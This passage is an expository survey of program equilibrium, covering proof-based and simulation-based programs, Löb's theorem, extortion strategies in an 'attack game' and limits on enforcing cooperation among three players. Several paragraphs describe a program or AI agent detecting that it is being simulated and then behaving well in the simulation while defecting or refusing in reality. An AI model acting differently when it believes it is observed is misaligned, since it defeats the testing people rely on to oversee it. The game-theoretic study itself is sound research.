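LaVictoire and colleagues mostly worked with searches of unlimited length, which no computer can carry out. Andrew Critch, the author of *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem*, proved a version for limited searches and published it in a logic journal in 2019. Write □ₖp for "there is a proof of p with at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement that mentions the limit, such as "two copies of DUPOC with limit k cooperate". For DUPOC, the theorem amounts to this:

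if ⊢ for all k, □ₖp(k) → p(k), then ⊢ for all k above some threshold, p(k).

The premise holds because a DUPOC that finds a proof of cooperation within its limit cooperates. The remaining step is to show that the proof fits within the limit. The general statement, "for all k above the threshold, p(k)", has a proof of fixed length. Proving the case for a particular k takes a few more lines containing the number k, which has only about log k digits in binary. For example, a limit of a trillion characters takes 40 binary digits to write. The length of the proof therefore grows with the logarithm of k while the limit grows with k itself, so the proof fits for every k beyond some point.

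The argument also has to account for the growth in proof length from "Ψ is provable" to "it is provable that Ψ is provable", because the second proof is longer than the first. Critch and colleagues assumed that it is longer by at most a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for their own proof system. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies this step only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

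Critch's paper extends the result to programs with different texts and different limits. Roughly, two programs will cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

Even a short proof may take a long time to find if a program tries every text in alphabetical order, because the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the search order, so a program could begin with the Löb argument and finish in a fraction of a second. They leave open whether two programs with practical search methods could do this on an ordinary computer, and how different the two programs could be.

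### Extortion by the same argument

None of these steps requires the outcome to be fair. In the attack game, suppose that the players submit these two programs:

- Player 1 submits the demanding program: *defect if there is a proof that the other program cooperates, otherwise attack*.
- Player 2 submits the yielding program: *cooperate if there is a proof that the other program defects, otherwise attack*.

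Let A now be the statement that the demanding program defects, and B the statement that the yielding program cooperates. ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B again follow from the texts of the programs, and the remaining steps are the same as before. The axioms prove "A and B", so if the limits are large enough, both searches succeed and the players get 3 and −1.

Soundness guarantees that no refusal escapes punishment. If player 2's program does anything other than cooperate, the statement that it cooperates is false, so the demanding program can't find a proof of it and attacks. Player 2 has these possibilities:

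| What player 2's program does | Proof of cooperation within the limit | Demanding program | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | found | defects | −1 |
| Cooperates | not found | attacks | −3 |
| Defects | impossible | attacks | −3 |
| Attacks | impossible | attacks | −4 |

Player 2 cannot get more than −1, and player 1 already has the highest payoff in the game, so the two programs form an equilibrium. If player 2 instead submitted a program that always cooperates, the demanding program would prove directly that it cooperates, and the payoffs would be the same. Löb's theorem is needed only when both programs make their compliance conditional.

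Proof search removes the need to agree on wording, but the players still have to agree on the outcome. If player 2 submits DUPOC against the demanding program, DUPOC finds no proof of cooperation, because the demanding program contains no instruction to cooperate, and so DUPOC defects. The demanding program then attacks, and the payoffs are −2 and −3. If both players submit the demanding program, both programs attack and each player gets −4.

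The demand can also involve chance. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with at least a certain probability, and then cooperates with that probability itself. Similarly, once a demanding program has proved that the other program always cooperates, it could cooperate with probability 0.2 and defect with probability 0.8. That would enforce payoffs of 2.8 for the demanding program and −0.4 for the other.

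With more than two players, proof search falls short of text comparison. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, notes that none of the known proof-based programs is enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players. One difficulty is identifying the deviator. Suppose player 2 deviates and player 3's program responds by punishing. Neither then plays the agreed action, so player 1's program finds no proof of compliance for either, and the failed searches don't show which one to punish. Comparing texts avoids this problem because player 3's text still matches the agreed program.

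### Punishing only on proof of wrongdoing

DUPOC and the demanding program punish unless they find proof of compliance. Critch and colleagues also studied the reverse, a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Because its proof system is sound, CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it, but two copies of CUPOD with large proof-search limits defect against each other. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

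The same thing happens in the attack game even when both players use a purely retaliatory program, which attacks if it finds a proof that the other program will attack and cooperates otherwise. If A and B are the statements that the two copies attack, then ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B, so by Löb's theorem both attack and get −4 each. The pair is not an equilibrium, since a player who switched to a program that always defects would get 3.

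A pre-emptive program does even worse. Critch and colleagues proposed one that defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. They stated that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program if its proof-search limit is large enough. If the program defects, the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects" is true because its premise is false. Any proof that the program defects can therefore be extended slightly into a proof of that statement, which is its condition for defecting. Since a proof of defection would thus lead the program to defect, Löb's theorem implies that it does defect. If the program attacked instead of defecting, it would attack every program for the same reason.

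Critch and colleagues advise human organisations to adopt DUPOC-like policies before becoming transparent. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they then open their records to each other, a prediction of betrayal can become self-fulfilling.

Critch and colleagues also conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Their argument from symmetry has a gap. Exchanging the letters C and D turns each program into the other, so the match stays the same except that the players switch places. The exchange should also reverse both moves, which is possible only if the programs make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The gap is that exchanging the letters in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof system. A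 proof about cooperation might be shorter than the corresponding proof about defection, so one search could succeed while the other failed.

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by specifying a proof system that treats the two letters alike. It adds two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, but doesn't specify which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length, so two searches that differ only by this swap either both succeed or both fail. In this system the conjecture holds for every limit on proof length. In the plain dilemma, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates because it can't find a proof of that defection within the limit, so DUPOC's owner gets 3 and CUPOD's owner gets −1.

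Duclaux and colleagues formalized their results, including this argument, in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which software verifies every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months, using definitions and statements that the researchers had designed. About 96,000 lines establish the degree-16 bound on the length of a proof that another proof exists. An earlier Lean project had covered only proofs with no limit on their length. The new one determines the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

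### Checking whether the other side would punish

DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2 and bring no punishment. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to earn the 3. It cooperates only if it finds two proofs: one that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot, and one that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. The second proof in effect shows that the other program threatens to punish defection. PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copies, and it defects against the unconditional cooperator. LaVictoire and colleagues defend that defection by comparing it to a person's dealings with a cold virus, which can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma even though nobody feels obliged to repay a mild virus by spreading it.

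Proving that an agent will carry out a threat requires stronger axioms than proving that it will cooperate. When DUPOC reads an unconditional defector, it defects because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Proving that DUPOC will defect therefore requires proving that no such proof exists. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including the false one that the defector cooperates, so proving that the search fails means proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

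Löb's theorem shows that Peano Arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. Let p be a contradiction. Since p is false, "if p is provable, then p is true" is equivalent to "p is not provable", which means that the axioms are consistent. If the axioms proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem they would also prove p, and so would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to similar sets of axioms.

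PrudentBot avoids this problem by running its second search in a stronger system, which LaVictoire and colleagues call PA+1. PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and it can prove that DUPOC and PrudentBot defect against an unconditional defector. If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for both searches, it could not cooperate with its own copies, because neither copy could verify the other's threat.

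### Different designs and different games

Players who have never spoken might choose different designs as well as different wording. Oesterheld examined four designs: DUPOC, PrudentBot, CIMCIC and the ε-grounded FairBot. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the other program's. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. Any two of the four cooperate with each other, and each such pair is an equilibrium. None of them cooperates with the text-matching program.

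Löb's theorem covers the mixed pairs too. When DUPOC meets the copying program, a proof that the copying program cooperates would make DUPOC cooperate, and the copying program would then cooperate as well. The axioms therefore imply that if the copying program provably cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, they then imply that it cooperates. The copying program cooperates with probability ε even against an unconditional defector, so PrudentBot has to accept a proof that the copying program defects against such an opponent with probability 1 − ε, instead of requiring a proof that it always does. Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on the length of proofs, which matter more for PrudentBot than for DUPOC.

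*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (Mennen, 2017) extended proof-based play to games with any number of players and actions. In one construction, the players start from an equilibrium in which each submits a definite program, and they aim for an outcome that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Each new program plays its part in the better outcome if it proves that all the others play theirs, and otherwise falls back on the original equilibrium. By Löb's theorem, the programs reach the better outcome, and a player who deviates alone gets no more than in the original equilibrium.

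In the attack game, the players could start from mutual defection and aim for mutual cooperation. Like the demanding program, the resulting program would search for a proof of compliance, but if the search failed it would defect instead of attacking. Defecting can't push the other player's payoff below 0, so the program could not enforce the outcome with payoffs 3 and −1.

The approach has limits in other games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the programs can't randomise, the program game has no equilibrium, even when players choose their programs at random. Each player can answer any mixture of programs the other uses with a program that wins with probability as close to 1 as desired. An equilibrium does exist if the programs themselves can randomise.

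Mennen also considered a dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and exploiting a cooperator gives the exploiter 10 and the victim 0. Taking turns exploiting each other would give each player 5 on average, but players who randomize their actions independently can reach only about 3.29 each. Proof-based programs can reach 5 each without a shared coin. Each player picks one of two programs at random, and the combination determines who exploits whom, much as the two sealed numbers do in the lottery of Kalai and colleagues. With only two programs per player, this is not an equilibrium, because an unconditional defector can exploit both programs of one of the players. Mennen found an equilibrium that gives each player 5, but it requires them to draw from an infinite list of increasingly complex programs.

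### Compliance that no short proof can show

A program can comply with a demand and still be punished if no proof of its compliance fits within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with CupodTrollBot, which defects if it proves that the other program's text is exactly that of CUPOD, and otherwise cooperates. When it meets DUPOC, the texts differ, so it cooperates, but only because its search fails. DUPOC therefore needs a proof, within its own limit of k symbols, that a search with the same limit finds nothing.

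When a program's search for a proof fails, its next move may have no proof within the same length limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. AntiBot therefore defects, but no proof that it does so fits within k symbols.

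Whether the proof about CupodTrollBot fits depends on how many symbols it takes to prove that the proof system has no short contradictions. If a contradiction were provable in somewhat fewer than k symbols, anything could be derived from it, including the false statement that DUPOC's text is CUPOD's. CupodTrollBot would find that derivation and defect. A proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates must therefore rule out contradictions up to nearly that length. For any given n, the system can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many such proofs to check. Logicians know that this takes at least nᵋ symbols for some ε above zero, but in November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues described whether about n symbols are enough as an open question, which they call the bounded consistency problem.

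DUPOC defects against the cooperating CupodTrollBot if the proof is too long, and both cooperate if it fits within the length limit. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main tables that the proof is too long, then repeat the analysis assuming it fits, since no theorem establishes which is true. The same problem affects PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version with a length limit, which Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem, but it runs both of its searches in the same proof system. Two copies of this version defect against each other if the proof that a search fails is too long, and cooperate if it fits.

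In the attack game, both players do worse when the demanding program's limit is too low for the proof it needs. Suppose player 1 submits the demanding program with limit k and player 2 submits CupodTrollBot with the same limit. CupodTrollBot cooperates, as player 1 demands. If the demanding program can't prove this within k symbols, it attacks, and the payoffs are −2 and −3 instead of 3 and −1. Player 1 could reduce the risk by setting a much higher limit, because the failure of any particular search can be proved if the proof may be long enough. But the players submit their programs at the same time, so player 1 can't know how high a limit player 2's program will require.

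Player 2 can remove the risk more easily by submitting a program whose compliance is easy to prove, such as one that always cooperates. Critch and colleagues see it as an advantage of DUPOC that it rewards cooperation only when the other program's code is clear enough to verify. The demanding program creates the same incentive for clear code, because player 2 receives a payoff of −3 if its code is unclear.

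A program with milder fallbacks would face a related difficulty. Critch and colleagues describe a dilemma with a third action, encroachment, which is more tempting than defection and more harmful to the other player. They ask for a program that cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, defects if it can prove only mutual defection, and encroaches if it can prove neither. To prove mutual defection, the program has to take into account that a search for a proof of mutual cooperation has already failed. They leave building such a program as an open problem.

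## Threats triggered by a simulated move

A program can also determine another program's move by running it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest such program runs the other program with its own text as input, cooperates if the other program does, and otherwise defects. If only player 1 submits it, player 2 does best with a program that cooperates. Howard pointed out that the two programs simulate each other forever if both players submit it.

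*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) breaks this regress with the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting action.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Player 1's program has a 5 percent chance of cooperating at once. If it doesn't, it runs player 2's program, which also has a 5 percent chance of cooperating at once, and so on. The chance that this chain reaches k simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is about 0.6 percent for k = 100 and shrinks towards zero as k grows. The programs therefore halt with probability 1, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε = 19 simulations. The innermost program cooperates and every program above it copies that action, so both players are certain to cooperate, and ε affects only the running time.

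Against other programs, ε also affects the incentives. Suppose player 2's program cooperates with probability q when it reads player 1's program. Player 1's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Player 1's cooperation is worth 3 to player 2, and player 2's own cooperation costs 1, so player 2's average payoff is

u₂ = 3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + q(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below two thirds, player 2's expected payoff increases with q, so player 2 does best by always cooperating, which gives a payoff of 2. Always defecting gives only 3ε, or 0.15 when ε is 0.05. The two players don't need to choose the same ε. In the 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld states that two such programs form an equilibrium if neither ε exceeds two thirds and at least one is above zero. One player can leave out the random stop, because the other player's program will end the chain.

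### Extortion by simulation

In the attack game, player 1 can submit a demanding program of the same kind:

1. With probability ε, defect.
2. Otherwise, run the other program. If it cooperates, defect. If it does anything else, attack.

Player 2's program receives the text of player 1's program as input in both the simulation and the real game, so it can't comply in the simulation and then refuse in the real game.

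Let r be the probability that player 2's program refuses the demand by defecting. Player 1's program attacks with probability (1 − ε)r. If player 1 attacks, player 2 gets −3 by cooperating or defecting. If player 1 defects, player 2 gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The average works out to

u₂ = −1 − (1 − 2ε)r − (1 − ε)r².

Always refusing gives player 2 a payoff of −3 + 3ε, which is worse than −1 if ε is below two thirds. Refusing occasionally is harder to deter. When r is small, the last term hardly matters, and player 2 gains by refusing if 1 − 2ε is negative. The demand therefore holds against every rate of refusal only if ε is at most one half.

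| ε | Player 2 never refuses | Refuses a quarter of the time | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | −1.26 | −2.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.03 | −1.5 |
| 0.6 | −1 | −0.98 | −1.2 |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.92 | −0.9 |

The difference arises because the simulation and the real game use separate random draws. Refusing saves player 2 one point, but only when player 1 isn't attacking. If player 2 always refuses, player 1 attacks most of the time, so refusing rarely saves that point. When player 2 refuses only occasionally, it usually does so when there is no attack, and most of the attacks come when it is cooperating.

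When ε is at most one half, the demanding program and a program that always cooperates form an equilibrium with payoffs 3 and −1. Even with a small ε, the chain of simulations ends after one step in this equilibrium, because a program that always cooperates runs no simulations.

As with proof search, the players have to agree on the outcome. Suppose player 1 submits the demanding program and player 2 submits the ε-grounded FairBot, both with ε = 0.1. Player 2's program cooperates only when its random stop comes up, so player 1's program attacks 81 percent of the time. Player 2's program copies the move from its own simulation, which is usually an attack. The average payoffs are about −3.2 for player 1 and −3.3 for player 2. If player 2's program defected instead of copying the attack, the averages would be about −1.6 and −2.4.

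### One move as the last round of a repeated game

Oesterheld compares the copying program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random stop corresponds to the first round, when there is no previous move to copy, and each simulation adds a round. The same translation turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs, as long as the strategies respond only to the opponent's latest action.

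Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, made the connection exact for players that share a simulator instead of each running their own. Before two AI agents play a game, a device shows them a simulation of themselves playing it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single simulation doesn't produce cooperation. Agents that have watched it know they are in the real game, so they defect. The simulated agents then have no reason to cooperate either, because their actions can't change what the real agents do.

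The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation before they act, as do the agents in that simulation, and so on. To stop the regress, the device has some probability, say 1 percent, of not starting each new simulation. The deepest pair of agents acts first, without having seen anything. The pair one level up sees that round and then acts, and so on up to the real agents, who act last. Only the real actions count for payoffs, but no agent can tell whether it is real. However many simulated rounds an agent has seen, the chance that it is real is 1 percent.

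Kovarik and colleagues prove that this gives the same expected payoffs as an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts for 1 percent less than the one before. In the simulated game, the probability that a given round is the real one also falls by 1 percent with each round, so the two games weight their rounds equally and have the same equilibria. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies to the simulated game too. If the device is reliable enough, every feasible list of payoffs above the threat points can occur in equilibrium.

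The agents can sustain cooperation with a grim trigger, cooperating until somebody defects and defecting from then on. Kovarik and colleagues point out that a grim trigger can also support extortion. For example, whenever the number of simulated rounds is divisible by ten, one agent might have to cooperate while the other defects. With the payoffs of the plain dilemma and a 1 percent chance of stopping, the favoured agent would average about 2.1 and the other about 1.7.

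A fixed limit on the number of simulations undermines this. Agents that see the maximum number of rounds know that they are real and that nobody will react to their actions, so they defect. In the plain dilemma, the agents one level down then have nothing to lose by defecting, and the same reasoning leads agents at every other level to defect. Kovarik and colleagues note that some other games allow better outcomes even with a fixed limit.

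The attack game is one of these, because the agents can threaten something worse than the defection they already expect. Suppose the device allows at most three simulated rounds and starts each with probability 0.8. The real decision then comes after zero, one, two or three simulated rounds with probabilities of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. The agents could cooperate in the first three cases, defect in the last, and attack after any violation. An agent that violates this arrangement gains 1 in one of the less likely cases but loses 3 in the most likely one. If both agents comply, each averages about 0.98 instead of 0. The agents must be committed to carrying out the threat even at a loss to themselves, because an agent that knows its decision is real gains nothing by attacking.

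Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to make players better off in practice, even though the folk theorem also allows worse outcomes. To use it, each player must hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and players would presumably do this only if they expected to gain. That safeguard depends on what happens if a player refuses. If the players then play the attack game without programs, player 2 can expect 0 from mutual defection and has no reason to accept −1. In a program game, player 1's demanding program applies whether or not player 2 wants to take part.

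An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), studies one-sided simulation. One player can give up some payoff to simulate the other, then choose the best reply to the action observed. Because only one side simulates, there is no infinite regress. But no known method can decide in reasonable time, for every large game, whether this option creates an equilibrium better than every equilibrium of the original game.

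### Why a third player breaks the older program

With three players, the natural extension of Oesterheld's program runs both of the other programs unless it stops at random, which it does with probability ε. Each call therefore leads to 2(1 − ε) new calls on average. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one, so the calls can keep multiplying forever. Cooper and colleagues show that the chance of finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5 percent when ε is 0.05.

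Simulating just one randomly chosen player avoids this and is enough in some games. In a three-player dilemma where each player either gives everyone 1 or keeps 2, a program that copies a random other player can sustain full cooperation if ε is at most one third. It doesn't matter who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone.

It does matter in the game, from the discussion of Tennenholtz's theorem, where player 1 can fine player 2 or player 3. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and finds a defection, player 2 might be the culprit or might be punishing player 3. Cooper and colleagues prove that the older program can't solve this problem, however it chooses whom to simulate.

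### Simulation with shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to make all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and a program that runs another can decide which part of the sequence to pass on. The program works as follows:

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this T.
2. If T is zero, play the opening move.
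3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including this one, on the sequence with its first T numbers removed, then with T − 1 removed, and so on down to one.
4. Treat the results as the history of a repeated game with T past rounds, and choose an action in response.

For example, let ε be 0.1 and let the sequence begin 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 2. With both removed, the sequence begins with 0.04, and the simulated programs play their opening moves. With only the first removed, it begins 0.35, 0.04, and the simulated programs respond to one past round. The real programs receive the full sequence and respond to two past rounds. A simulated program always has fewer past rounds than the program that runs it, so the process ends. A program's input doesn't show how many numbers have been removed from the front, so it doesn't show whether the program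 is real or simulated.

With three players and T = 10, each real program would set off more than a million simulations if no results were stored, because every simulated program repeats the simulations of all the earlier rounds. Most of these are duplicates, since each round has only three distinct simulations, one per player. If the programs store and reuse each result, 30 simulations are enough. Cooper and colleagues prove that for small ε the average running time is infinite without stored results. With stored results, it is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided that the rule for responding to the history is quick to compute.

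These programs satisfy a folk theorem. They can achieve any feasible payoffs above every player's threat point in equilibrium if ε is small enough. Feasible payoffs include those that require a shared coin, so the programs could take turns fighting and relinquishing in the game of Kalai and colleagues. Because the programs can remember the whole history, they can identify the first player to deviate and use a punishment specific to that player.

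Sharing random numbers also strengthens extortion in the attack game. Suppose player 1's program defects until player 2 refuses to cooperate, and then attacks in every later round. Player 2 gains one point if the first refusal occurs in the real round and loses two if it occurs in an earlier, simulated round. The first refusal is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely to occur in an earlier round as in the real one, so the extortion works if 2(1 − ε)/ε is at least 1, which means that ε is at most two thirds. With separate random numbers, the limit was one half, because player 2 could refuse on one occasion and suffer the attack on another. The shared sequence makes the refusal and the attack fall on the same occasion.

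Each program also has a private source of random numbers, which a player could use to separate the two again. Cooper and colleagues therefore have their programs detect when another program's action might depend on private numbers and treat this as a violation. The rule could also catch harmless behaviour. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Filan questioned whether players would agree on such a rule, and Oesterheld conceded that some games might call for private randomness, for instance to choose a password.

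The players could generate the shared sequence themselves, much as in the jointly controlled lottery of Kalai and colleagues. Each player would include a random string of digits in their program, and the programs would combine the strings and generate the sequence from the result. But a finite string can produce only finitely many sequences, so T has a maximum. A program that detected this maximum could infer that it was not being simulated and defect safely. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this impractical to exploit, but leave the question for later work.

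The folk theorem also requires all the programs to use the same ε and the same source of numbers. If their values of ε differ, they still halt, at the latest when a number falls below the smallest ε. But they then disagree about which round they are in, and the comparison with a repeated game no longer holds. Oesterheld described this need for coordination to Filan as a drawback that the original two-player program doesn't have.

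### The pirates

Without a shared sequence, each program has to use its own random numbers for its simulations. Cooper and colleagues show what goes wrong with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A defector normally gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. At most two can succeed, so if all three defect, the third gets nothing.
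- If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.
- A single lawyer can't stop a defector. If nobody defects, the pirate who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

Two pirates who both hire a lawyer can limit the third's payoff to 9, so the outcome that pays everyone 10 is individually rational. With shared random numbers, the programs can enforce this outcome by cooperating until somebody deviates and then hiring lawyers. A pirate who defects gains 4 if the defection falls in the real round and loses at least 1 if it falls in an earlier one, so the threat deters defection if ε is at most one fifth.

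Suppose the random numbers are private and pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. It decides whether to defect by reading the random number just after the one that ends its count of rounds. The programs that simulate it remove numbers only from the front of the sequence and never reach that number. Within any one pirate's simulations, pirate 1 therefore defects in every round or in none, so simulating more rounds does not improve the chance of detecting the defection. Pirates 2 and 3 each detect it independently, with probability at most 3/4.

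Both hire lawyers with probability at most 9/16, in which case pirate 1 gets 9. The rest of the time, pirate 1 gets 14 with probability 3/4 and 10 otherwise, for an average of 13. The overall average is

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75.

If pirates 2 and 3 respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. No other response punishes pirate 1 more, so defecting three quarters of the time always earns pirate 1 more than the 10 from cooperating. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium of these programs.

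The threat fails because it requires two pirates to act together. In pirate 2's simulations, pirate 1 may defect and pirates 2 and 3 may both hire lawyers in response, while in pirate 3's simulations everyone cooperates. In the real game, pirate 2 then hires a lawyer alone, which has no effect on a defector. Oesterheld described the same problem to Filan, saying that each player coordinates a punishment with simulated partners, but the real partners may have observed something else.

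### What simulation cannot enforce

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, full cooperation in the pirate game can't be an equilibrium for any programs in a broad class that learn about the others only by running them. These programs may run the others against different opponents, as long as those opponents also use nothing but simulation. Without this restriction, a program could run its opponent against one that compares source code and find out how the opponent's code is written. A further condition stops programs from punishing a deviation by running forever.

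The proof measures a program's depth, meaning how many layers deep its simulations go, which may vary at random between runs. Suppose pirate 1 defects only when its depth is at least t, where t is the largest number that its depth reaches with probability 3/4 or more. Another program can detect this only if its simulations go at least one layer deeper. The others can't deter pirate 1 by defecting, because getting 14 with probability 3/4 is already worth 10.5 on average. They have to hire lawyers, which deters pirate 1 only if pirate 2's depth reaches t + 1 with probability at least 3/4.

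Pirate 2 could then defect whenever its own depth is at least t + 1. By the same calculation, pirate 1's depth would have to reach t + 2 with probability at least 3/4 to deter that. But t is the largest number that pirate 1's depth reaches with at least that probability. Each pirate would therefore have to simulate more deeply than the other, which is impossible.

Simulation-based programs without shared random numbers therefore cannot enforce every outcome that text-matching programs can under Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Text-matching programs need no random numbers to identify a deviator, since they all compare the same texts and get the same result. Cooper and colleagues leave open which outcomes simulation can enforce.

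Games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action, are an exception. Average payoffs in these games depend only on how often each player takes each action, not on which actions occur together, so punishers don't need to coordinate. Cooper and colleagues prove that private random numbers are enough to enforce any feasible payoffs above the threat points, as long as players can achieve those payoffs without a shared coin.

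The game with the fines is of this type. Player 1 fines the first player to defect, and players 2 and 3 defect once anybody has defected. If player 2 defects with probability q, its expected gain is 5q before any punishment. Players 1 and 3 each detect the defection with probability at least q(1 − ε), and each punishment lowers player 2's payoff by three points. The expected net gain is therefore at most 5q − 6q(1 − ε), which is negative when ε is below 1/6.

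The plain dilemma is also additively separable, so its limit is two thirds at every rate of defection. The attack game is not additively separable, because player 2 loses a point by cooperating when player 1 defects but loses nothing when player 1 attacks. This is why occasional refusal requires a lower limit than outright refusal.

Running the other program more than once can also deter occasional violations. In a trust game from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has $3 to keep or send. Sending doubles it, and player 2 then keeps all $6 or returns $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money only if the simulated program returns $4. If player 2's program keeps all $6 with probability 1/4, player 2 averages $2.25, more than the $2 from always returning $4. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both return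 $4, player 2 averages about $1.69 with the same program and can't average more than $2 with any probability of keeping the $6.

This works because player 2's program plays fair and runs no simulations. If both programs simulated each other twice, the calls could multiply as they do with three players. Cooper and colleagues sketch a more general program that takes several samples of each earlier round, but they have not proved what it can enforce.

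### Simulation compared with proof

Neither simulation nor proof search depends on how the other program's text is laid out. A program that simulates its opponent also responds identically to any two programs that always act the same way. But a proof-based program might comply with one and punish the other if only the first has a short proof of its behaviour.

Simulation lets some violations go unpunished. A program that always defects gets 3ε on average against the ε-grounded FairBot, but 0 against a proof-based program that never cooperates with a defector. Similarly, a program that makes a demand and simulates the other side's response fails to attack with probability ε, even if the other side always refuses. Making ε smaller makes unpunished violations rarer but lengthens the chain of simulations when both programs simulate.

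Filan called this repeated simulation wasteful, because two proof-based programs can reach a decision with one argument whose length doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld replied that a program could recognise the pattern, draw the number of simulations at random and work out the result without running them. For two copies of the ε-grounded FairBot, the result is always cooperation. This shortcut relies on analysing the other program's code, as the proof-based approach does.

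Simulation has an advantage over proof when the other program is opaque. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, about which it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful. Running the network doesn't require understanding how it works, so a player who wants to threaten its owner could simulate it even if no proof of its compliance exists.

However, the simulation has to be indistinguishable from the real situation. Kovarik and colleagues describe two people who each submit a program to decide how much to donate to a charity, based only on a list of simulated donations. A trusted third party runs the programs, and nothing in their input shows whether a run is real. If the programs had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build a convincing replica of the bank. A program that detected the replica could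 donate in the simulation and refuse in reality.

Time limits can cause the opposite error. A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. The program can therefore defect against an opponent that would have cooperated. In the attack game, a demanding program with such a limit would attack a slow program that complies, and the payoffs would be −2 and −3, the same as when a search for a proof is too short.

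Player 1 will also find it harder to learn by simulation whether player 2 would punish a refusal. Player 1 could run player 2's program against one that always defects. But player 2's program can read its opponent's source code, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows that it can respond differently in such a test than in the real game. Running it against player 1's own program avoids this problem, but shows only how it responds to the move that program actually makes, not how it would respond to a different move.

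Defecting against a program that seems harmless can also be a mistake. Oesterheld described to Filan how a player could choose at random from a series of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against the first gains if it meets the first, but it loses the second's cooperation. The chance of meeting the other programs can therefore protect the first, even though the first contains no threat.

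## When payoffs or code are partly hidden

Player 1 can demand the outcome with payoffs 3 and −1 because player 1 knows that an attack would leave player 2 with −3, and player 1's program can check whether player 2's program complies. A player who doesn't know the other side's payoffs may threaten someone whom the punishment wouldn't hurt, and a program that can't read the other program may fail to detect a refusal.

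### Threatening a player of unknown type

Game theorists model hidden payoffs as a Bayesian game. Each player has a type, which is their private information, such as their own payoffs. The types are random, with probabilities that every player knows, and each player learns only their own type before submitting a program.

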